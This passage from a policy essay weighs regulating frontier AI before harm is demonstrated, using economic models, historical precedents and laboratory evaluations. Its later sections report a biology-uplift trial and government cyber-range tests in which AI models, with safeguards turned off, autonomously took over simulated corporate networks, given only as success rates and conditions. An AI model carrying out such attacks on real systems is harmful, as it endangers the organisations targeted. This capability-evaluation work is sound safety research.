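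Supporters of early law can use this argument when a developer wants to publish a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer cannot recall the weights once other people have copies.

Opponents of early regulation can also appeal to irreversibility, because laws are hard to undo. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems tend to be "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". They give the example of the $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, California would have had to pass another one to change the threshold. The law in this example would have become too weak, but a law that is too strict can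 be just as hard to amend.

Option value is a reason to prefer the choice that leaves more options open, and how many a statute leaves open depends a lot on its design. A legislature can end a reporting duty without much lasting effect, and it can write an expiry date into the law from the start. A long ban on training is harder to undo, because researchers may move abroad and repeal does not help patients who died waiting for a treatment.

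### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman combine learning and irreversibility in one model. Every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, it strikes at a random time, and from then on the technology does damage wherever people use it. Only some sectors can then switch back to the old technology. The damage grows with the new technology's capability.

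Society lowers μ, its probability that a disaster is coming, with each year that passes without one. If λ, the yearly rate at which a coming disaster would strike, is 5%, then μ falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty quiet years and about 3% after forty.

A planner acting for the whole of society should then switch a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

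N − O > μ × λ × η × [ O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − gₙ) ]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and gₙ and gₒ are the rates at which the two technologies improve. The probability of getting stuck is η, the discount rate is ρ, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The bracketed term is a stuck sector's total loss, which is the old output it gives up plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Sectors where little can go wrong pass this test early, while dangerous ones have to wait until μ has fallen and the new technology has improved further relative to the old one.

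In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should generally adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly when possible damages exceed the technology's output. Faster improvement makes a future disaster worse, and it makes a short delay matter less relative to the large benefits still to come. Their example assumes a starting disaster probability of 20%, a 50% chance of getting stuck, damages of one to five times output, 2% annual improvement in the old technology and a 4% discount rate. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

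The direction of this result is more believable than the number of years. The model divides damage by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. That gap is 1.4 percentage points in the slower case and 0.2 in the faster one, so the same damage counts seven times as much in the faster case. A slightly higher discount rate would change the answer a great deal. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

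In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes, though liability law might increase their share. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform even if it were disastrous for democracy. A single tax on every sector can slow adoption but cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely and higher-damage sectors may not use the technology until a set date. They prove that some version of this rule is better than no regulation when companies bear only part of the damage.

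Acemoglu and Lensman's model offers an argument for regulating before harm is demonstrated, because its planner acts on a 20% probability of disaster when none has happened. But the argument supports rules on where people use AI, which resemble the EU AI Act's high-risk categories more than a statute on frontier developers. Damage in the model occurs only in sectors that have adopted the technology, so it does not cover an event like the Hugging Face breach, which began during a developer's own tests. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and ask readers to interpret its conclusions with caution.

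### Who does the learning

The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he instead assumes that harm comes to light only when people use AI in the real world.

Using AI early has an extra benefit if early use reveals whether it is harmful. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. Someone who will learn nothing should use it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals the truth. At a 35% probability of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.4. The second period has an expected gain of 0.65, because there is a 65% chance that AI has proved harmless and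 people stop using it otherwise. The expected total is a gain of 0.25, so it makes sense to start.

Gans's argument for learning from real-world use assumes that people can stop using the technology. He finds that if adoption is irreversible, there is again a reason for caution, although some early use may still be best. His argument therefore works best for harms that spread gradually and that society can correct, such as some effects on jobs. It is weaker for catastrophic harms, because society might learn of the danger only when the catastrophe happens.

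*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds another possibility, that someone devotes resources to learning. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among improving its AI systems, making them safer and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger later. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces this to 51%. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

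His analysis of delay is useful even to readers who doubt his numbers. Each month that a capable model is in use carries some danger, and so does each step up in capability. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds months of danger and leaves the danger of each step unchanged. Delay can still help, because it gives researchers more time to make each step safer. On this account, a law that slowed developers down without producing any safety knowledge could raise the total risk.

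### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A statute costs $2 billion a year. The danger is real with probability q, and if it is real, there is a 5% chance each year of a $1 trillion loss. The statute halves that chance. There is no discounting, and a loss in one year does not change the risk in the next.

If the danger is real, the expected loss is $50 billion a year. The statute prevents $25 billion of that loss and costs $2 billion, a net saving of $23 billion a year. If the danger is not real, the statute wastes the $2 billion.

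Suppose first that the legislature will learn the truth next year whether or not it acts now, and can then pass or repeal the statute accordingly. In that case, acting now adds one year of protection, worth $25 billion times q. This exceeds the $2 billion cost only when q is above 8%.

Now suppose that q is 5% and that only the statute can reveal whether the danger is real, perhaps because it makes developers hand over their test results. In the first year the statute saves an expected $1.25 billion and costs $2 billion, a loss of $0.75 billion. In the second year there is a 5% chance that the legislature has learned the danger is real, and it then keeps the statute, for a net value of $23 billion. Otherwise it repeals the statute. The second year is therefore worth an expected $1.15 billion, so acting now gains $0.4 billion over the two years. A legislature that waited would have learned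 nothing by the second year and would have no more reason to act than before. The break-even probability falls to about 4.2%.

An opponent can argue the reverse, that the legislature can learn the truth only from a year without the statute, much as in Gans's model. The legislature then gives up the informed choice if it acts now, and over two years q has to be above about 15%.

Irreversibility can shift the threshold for acting now further. Suppose that, as in the first case, the legislature learns at no cost after a year whether the danger is real, but the comparison covers ten years. If the statute cannot be repealed during that time, it may cost $18 billion over the nine remaining years for unneeded protection. Acting now is then worthwhile only if the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 47%. Suppose instead that the statute is easy to repeal but the technology becomes entrenched,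 so that a statute passed a year late cuts the risk by only a quarter. If the danger is real, delay then adds $12.5 billion of expected loss in each of the nine later years, and the threshold falls to about 1.5%.

| Assumption | Acting now pays when q is above |
|---|---|
| Waiting a year settles the question for free | 8% |
| Only the statute reveals the truth (two years) | 4.2% |
| Only a year without the statute reveals the truth (two years) | 15% |
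| Free answer after a year, but no repeal for ten years | 47% |
| Free answer after a year, but a late statute is half as effective for nine years | 1.5% |

Two legislators could agree that q is 10% and still vote differently, because one worries about a law that nobody can repeal and the other about a technology that nobody can control. They could also disagree about how much of the risk the statute would remove. If it removed a twentieth instead of half, the 8% in the first case would become 80%.

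### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, propose a policy they call radical optionality, which is based on the value of keeping choices open. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build up the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

The argument for preparing now to oversee AI rests on the assumptions that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that what such systems would be able to do is deeply uncertain. It also depends on the assumptions that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity to provide it takes years. Someone who accepts all four has a good reason to start preparing now, but the case is much weaker for someone who rejects the first.

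Most of the concrete measures are process regulation, such as reporting, public disclosure and audits. Winter and Bullock also want protection for whistleblowers, more government testing, and definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. They think the burden on companies would be negligible. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. That seems to leave out the work of preparing the email's contents, but the burden would still have been small for companies of that size.

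The invented example shows why cheap information is attractive. Suppose a reporting law costs $0.1 billion for a year and doesn't reduce the risk, but reveals whether the danger is real. If the legislature then passes the $2 billion statute only if the danger is real, the reporting law pays for itself over two years whenever q is above about 0.4%. The weak point is the assumption that reports would settle the question. If they left the legislature almost as unsure as before, the reporting law would have little value.

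The "radical" part of the proposal is harder to accept. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that so much is at stake that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure many times over, even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted. Like the argument from catastrophic harm, whose usefulness for AI policy they question, this reasoning multiplies a small probability by an enormous stake. It could justify almost any programme, so it does not help a government choose between them. Particular measures, such as reporting rules and whistleblower protection, are justified well enough without it.

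Bullock (2026) acknowledges that to a libertarian, the proposal may look like giving the government power and promising that it will not invent reasons to use it, and he admits that he cannot rule out abuse. He still expects companies to benefit, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, a competent agency can act more precisely than an unprepared one. People who want strict rules now will think the proposal does too little, but Bullock argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo.

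A further problem is deciding when to use the option. The proposal is to regulate once it "becomes clear" that regulation is necessary, but it gives no general test for this. A 2024 call by scholars for "a high evidentiary standard" left a similar gap. Winter and Bullock do recommend if-then commitments as one kind of flexible rule, and a legislature could use them to set the test in advance. Without some power already in law, an agency that discovered a serious danger might have to wait for the legislature to act, perhaps for the 24 months supposed in Transformer. Granting a power to stop a release early, tied to a specific trigger, would avoid that wait, but the government would then hold the power before anyone had demonstrated the harm.

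## What earlier regulation of risky technologies shows

Nobody knows the probabilities needed to decide whether to wait before regulating frontier AI, so people on both sides turn to history. Supporters of early law tend to cite tobacco and climate change, where governments waited for decades. Opponents tend to cite nuclear power and the EU's data protection law, where they think governments regulated too much, and the early internet, where they think light rules worked well.

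These examples are easier to judge by the same four facts: when experts first credibly described the risk, when binding law arrived, what harm happened in between, and what the law cost. Choosing the first date always takes some judgement, because scientists may repeat a warning for years before most of their colleagues accept it.

| Case | Credible warning | Binding law | Harm in between | Cost of the law |
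|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco (US) | 1950 | 1965 for labels, 2009 for the product | Millions of early deaths | Tiny for labels |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1978 for US aerosols, 1987 treaty | Antarctic damage lasting until about 2066 | Lower than industry predicted |
| Fossil fuels | 1979 | 1997 treaty, in force 2005 | Continued warming | Large and disputed |
| New drugs (US) | 1959–61 | 1962 | Ten American babies with birth defects, thousands abroad | Fewer new drugs |
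| Nuclear power (US) | 1940s | 1954 | Very little from civilian reactors | Slower, dearer plants, only partly because of the law |
| Personal data (EU) | 1970s | 1995, then 2016 | Hard to measure | Less venture investment, probably fewer apps |
| Internet security (US) | 1976 | 1986, against hacking only | Large but poorly measured | Small, since it imposed few duties |

### Tobacco, the ozone layer and fossil fuels

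In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be smokers. The US surgeon general endorsed the link in 1964, and Congress required a warning on cigarette packets a year later. A label costs almost nothing, so it is hard to justify the fifteen-year delay. The Food and Drug Administration gained the power to regulate cigarettes themselves only in 2009. A later surgeon general estimated that smoking caused about 20 million premature deaths in the United States in the fifty years after 1964.

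The first statute, the 1965 act, also did some damage because it barred states from requiring any other health warning on the packet. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues point out that weak federal regulation pre-empted stronger state efforts. An early law can therefore make matters worse if it prevents stricter rules instead of setting a minimum standard.

Governments moved much faster on the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while researchers were still confirming that CFCs had caused the hole. Nobody could trace a particular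 case of skin cancer to CFCs, so this is probably the best precedent for legislating before anyone has demonstrated an injury.

CFCs were unusually easy to regulate. A few companies made most of the world's supply, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and substitutes turned out to be cheaper than much of the industry had predicted. DuPont made an early if-then commitment in 1975, when it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but it did not say what evidence would be enough. It announced a phase-out in March 1988, after the Montreal Protocol had been signed.

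Climate change had none of these advantages, because the whole economy ran on fossil fuels. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The first treaty with binding limits on emissions followed in 1997 and took effect in 2005, without the United States. Some of the best early forecasts came from the oil company Exxon. Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that most of the warming projections its scientists made between 1977 and 2003 had proved accurate, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use an industry's expertise but have independent assessors check its claims.

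### Demands for proof as a way to delay

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, explains part of the delay. Tobacco companies only had to keep open the question of whether cigarettes were safe, not prove that they were. In January 1954 they ran a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to fund research on smoking and health, and some of the money then went to studying other causes of disease. Industry spokesmen presented the remaining gaps in knowledge as an ongoing controversy, and reporters who wanted balance quoted both sides. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 internal memo. Oreskes and Conway found the same method, and often the same few scientists, in the disputes over acid rain, ozone and climate change.

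Casper and colleagues worry that calls for evidence-based AI policy can be used to delay regulation, as demands for more evidence were in earlier debates. They call this tactic the "Deny and Delay Playbook". They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess which is about AI. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third quotation, the one about AI, comes from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

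The similar wording of the quotations cannot show who is stalling, because people who rightly doubt a weak claim also ask for more evidence. The 1965 testimony was unreasonable because the surgeon general had reviewed thousands of articles the year before and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Lofgren was writing about mass-casualty events that had not happened, at a time when evaluators were still working out how to test for the danger. More useful questions are whether the person demanding proof is hiding evidence and whether any result would change their mind.

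There is little sign that AI companies are hiding evidence as tobacco companies did. Bommasani and colleagues decline to attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks. But the case for disclosure duties applies even to honest developers, because they hold much of the evidence.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies before its maker withdrew it in late 1961. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, the US Congress had passed a statute requiring companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, blocked thalidomide because she thought the testing was inadequate.

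The drug reached Americans anyway, because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs as experiments with almost no supervision. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 physicians received more than 2.5 million tablets. About 20,000 patients took them. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken the drug from domestic sources, but the United States narrowly avoided a much larger disaster.

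The 1962 amendments followed the thalidomide disaster but largely addressed a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on high prices for new drugs of doubtful value, and the main addition was a requirement that companies prove a drug works. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that Congress would have passed the law without thalidomide. A Cato Institute article (2024) cites two drug researchers who argued that the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. They may be right about approval, but the American injuries came from experimental use, which the law restricted. It required companies to get the FDA's clearance before testing a drug on people and, in general, the patient's consent. Legislators who wait for a disaster may not have a suitable bill ready.

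Peltzman's study is the best-known attempt to measure what the law cost. He first estimated how many new drugs would have reached the market without it. He fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, using prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed, and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new chemical entities (drugs whose formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1963 to 1970. The actual average was about 16.

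Britain regulated drugs less strictly, so comparing the two countries provides a check on Peltzman's model. American companies introduced 1.13 new chemical entities for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. The American flow was therefore about 54% lower than if it had kept pace with Britain's, compared with 66% in Peltzman's model for the same years. The British comparison may understate the effect, since many British drugs came from companies that also sold in America and had to meet its rules.

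Peltzman then asked how much money the law had saved. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, sales of a new drug should have dropped as doctors discovered the exaggeration. He found little sign of this and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. By Seidman's summary, the law saved patients roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, plus about $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net effect to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

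The estimate of missing drugs is more convincing than the estimate of their value. As Seidman points out, doctors generally learn little about a drug from experience without a large controlled trial, so steady sales may only mean that doctors never found out the drug didn't work. In its later review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, the FDA had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective by 1984, which supports this suspicion. Peltzman's article also leaves out the law's effect on safety, which matters most for a comparison with AI. He attempted that calculation in a longer study, but Seidman calls it highly speculative, because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented or which cures it delayed.

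Critics of the FDA called its delay in approving new drugs the "drug lag". William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found the United States well behind. A regulator has some reason to be too slow, because the victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, unlike the patients harmed by a delay. In the 1990s, Congress set deadlines for review to speed up approvals. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study of the deadlines' effect by Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, who examined approvals from 1950 to 2004. They reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

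This history is most relevant to proposals to license AI models before release. Even if Peltzman overstated the loss, a duty to prove a product safe and effective can block many products that no one will ever be able to identify. The history is much less relevant to a duty to publish test results, which would not keep a model off the market.

### Nuclear licensing

Congress required a federal licence for civilian reactors in 1954, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. There had been no civilian accident, but physicists understood the hazard well and the atomic bomb had shown the dangers of radiation. Companies needed one licence to build a reactor and another to operate it, and a rule change during construction could force them to redo finished work. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and closed in 1989 without ever operating commercially,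 because state and county officials would not support an evacuation plan.

Safety rules were one of several reasons nuclear construction declined in the United States, though opponents of regulation often mention only the rules. The federal government authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and costs rose steeply for plants under way when the Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules in 1979. But utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors several years before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. In a 2020 paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules were one important cause of rising construction costs among several, including falling productivity on building sites.

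The loss from overregulation could still be large. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If licensing stopped utilities from building some reactors, coal smoke probably killed people as a result. Those deaths would be an example of the overlooked risks of precaution that Sunstein describes.

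The two-stage licence may be the most useful detail for AI. Developers that need permission to release a model, but can apply only after training it, risk paying to train a model they can't release. Regulators could reduce that risk by announcing fixed rules before training, if they knew enough to write them.

### What the GDPR studies measured

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. It was strict but not especially early, since it built on a 1995 directive.

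Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, give the most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's cost. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the missing ones included future successes. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year or so fell almost as sharply. Using an economic model, they estimate a long-run loss of 32% of consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay. This estimate excludes any gain in privacy.

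Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been clearing out old and low-quality apps at about the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no similar collapse. This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of the apps, but it does not show that the law had no effect, and the Oxford group does not say that it does. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey could reach only developers still in business.

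The work on venture investment has a better design because it includes a comparison group. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) measured how investment in EU technology ventures changed after the law and subtracted the change in the United States over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Monthly deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). The drop was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. Some of the effect had faded after six months.

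The method works only if the law does not affect the comparison group. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month, and the law leads investors to move ten of them from Europe to America. Europe has lost ten deals, but the method also subtracts America's gain of ten, giving an estimated loss of twenty. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, names the lack of a clean control group as one of the main problems in studying the GDPR, since investors can move money freely and many foreign companies comply too. Jia and her co-authors found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, which gives their estimate some support, though investors could have moved money there as well.

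A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that foreign investors accounted for much of the decline in venture investment. It found 20.63% fewer monthly EU deals led by American investors. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, but that change was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, presumably because a local partner could judge the legal risk.

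The GDPR's benefits to Europeans are less clear. Johnson cites work showing that in the law's second year, EU companies stored 26% less data on Microsoft's cloud service relative to American companies, so the law did reduce data collection. Websites also cut the number of outside companies that tracked their visitors, but the trackers were back within months, and regulators did not fine the tracking industry until the end of 2020. In one survey, Polish students valued four of the new rights at €6.50 a month. This evidence is too limited to weigh against the losses, so the GDPR's net effect is unknown.

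The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, and it hurt small and new companies most. A statute on frontier developers would cover a handful of very large ones, so the 26% fall in deals after the GDPR is a poor guide to what such a statute would cost. The statute could more easily reproduce investors' uncertainty about what compliance requires, for instance if it imposed a duty of reasonable care like SB 1047's.

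### Two readings of the early internet

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should normally be free to try a new technology without asking permission, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear, mostly through existing law. He cites the internet as evidence. In his account, the Clinton administration decided in 1997 that the private sector should lead, and American companies went on to dominate online business while more heavily regulated European ones fell behind.

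American companies did win, but they had other advantages. Jia and colleagues report that over the past decade annual venture investment averaged 0.7% of GDP in the United States and 0.2% in the EU. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. Regulation could have caused some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

The internet is also a poor example of relying on lawsuits after harm occurs. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, so companies needed no prior approval and also avoided much of the later liability. Relying on such lawsuits to regulate AI would therefore be stricter than the approach taken to the internet.

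Critics point instead to computer security. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that documented 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and suggested ways to make systems safer. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted him under a 1986 law against hacking, but the weaknesses remained. The insecure design became harder to change as businesses moved online, an example of the Collingridge dilemma.

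The cost of this is uncertain. The California report cites an estimate that consumers lose 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, yet it also describes the damage as "millions of dollars annually". It is also unclear whether early legislation would have helped. The export of strong encryption was one of the few things the American government did regulate, and until about 2000 those controls led companies to ship weaker security to customers abroad. Officials in 1976 would have had to require the right protections for a network whose later uses almost nobody foresaw.

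### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember tobacco because it turned out to be deadly. A legislature deciding how to treat the next alarm needs to know how often past alarms were correct, and it cannot learn that from disasters alone. Suppose experts raise 100 alarms and ten are correct. Someone who studies only the ten disasters will find that in every case someone had asked for more proof and waiting was a mistake. That person will miss the other 90 cases, in which doubters also asked for more proof and were right.

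People write fewer books about false alarms than about disasters. In 1976 the US government feared a deadly influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and investigators linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. In 1977 Congress required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin, a sweetener that had caused tumours in rats. It dropped the requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the mechanism behind the rats' tumours did not apply to people. A fair collection of cases would include false alarms like these and warnings that prevented the predicted harm, though the two are very hard to tell apart because the harm does not occur in either case.

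AI may also be too different from earlier technologies for these comparisons to hold. Tobacco killed slowly enough that Congress could still save many lives by acting after doctors had counted the deaths. It might not have that chance if an AI system improved sharply within a year or spread a catastrophe across networks. On the other hand, a few companies train frontier models, so a government could enforce early rules on them more easily than on every website with a European visitor. The small number of companies would also make it easier to act quickly later.

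### Choosing a fair comparison

A comparison is fairer if it judges people by what they knew when they had to decide. By that standard, the delay in regulating tobacco looks much worse after 1964 than in 1950, and the early internet's designers look less careless. The laws being compared should also impose the same kind of duty, so cigarette labels are a guide to disclosure rules, while drug approval and reactor licences are guides to rules that require permission. The harms should be similar in size and speed. It also matters how many companies the law covers, whether they hold the evidence, and whether the law could have changed the outcome at the time.

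No case here matches frontier AI on all of these points. The GDPR is a weak match on almost every one, though the research on it is good. Ozone is a better match than most because there were few producers, the harm was potentially global, and governments acted before anyone could count victims. But scientists could check the predictions of Molina and Rowland's theory by sending balloons and aircraft into the upper atmosphere. How strong a precedent ozone is for AI depends on how well developers and governments can test a model before it does any harm.

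## What laboratory tests show before harm occurs

A laboratory test measures what a model, or a person using it, can do under conditions the testers choose. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network. Predicting real harm from this means assuming that the model could do the same outside the test (capability) and that someone could get hold of it and defeat its safeguards (access). It also means assuming that this person would want to attack, or that the model would attack without being asked (intent), and that the attack would get past the target's security (defences) and do a great deal of damage (scale).

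Most tests measure only capability, because the testers supply the model, give it the order and decide which defences to include. If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. In practice they are linked, because a model that is better at breaking in is probably also better at evading defences, and a cheap model lets more people try.

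Forecasters discount test results heavily for these reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what would follow if a laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful at the biology needed to build a virus. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which would still be a very serious increase.

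### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research non-profit. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

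Researchers gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions off, while another 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

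The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

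The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining equipment. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine, and a determined attacker might use the tools better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

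Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a newer study of work done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. AI therefore seems to help novices much more with analysis than with hands-on lab work.

### Simulated company networks

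Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out a cyberattack by themselves. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test in which it directed the Anthropic model to take over a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never finished.

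In the simulation, the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six successes in ten attempts for a newer version of the same model. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

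AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, which contained a chain of weaknesses for models to find, Zero Energy had no planted route in and ran automated software that watches for attacks. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it was able to complete, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*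 (2026).

These results are strong, but the tests had important limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse and, because of a technical conflict, a Windows protection for passwords. No human security team was watching, and the network had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in, although they still had no login details. AISI plans to correct this error and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

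### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear positive result from four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

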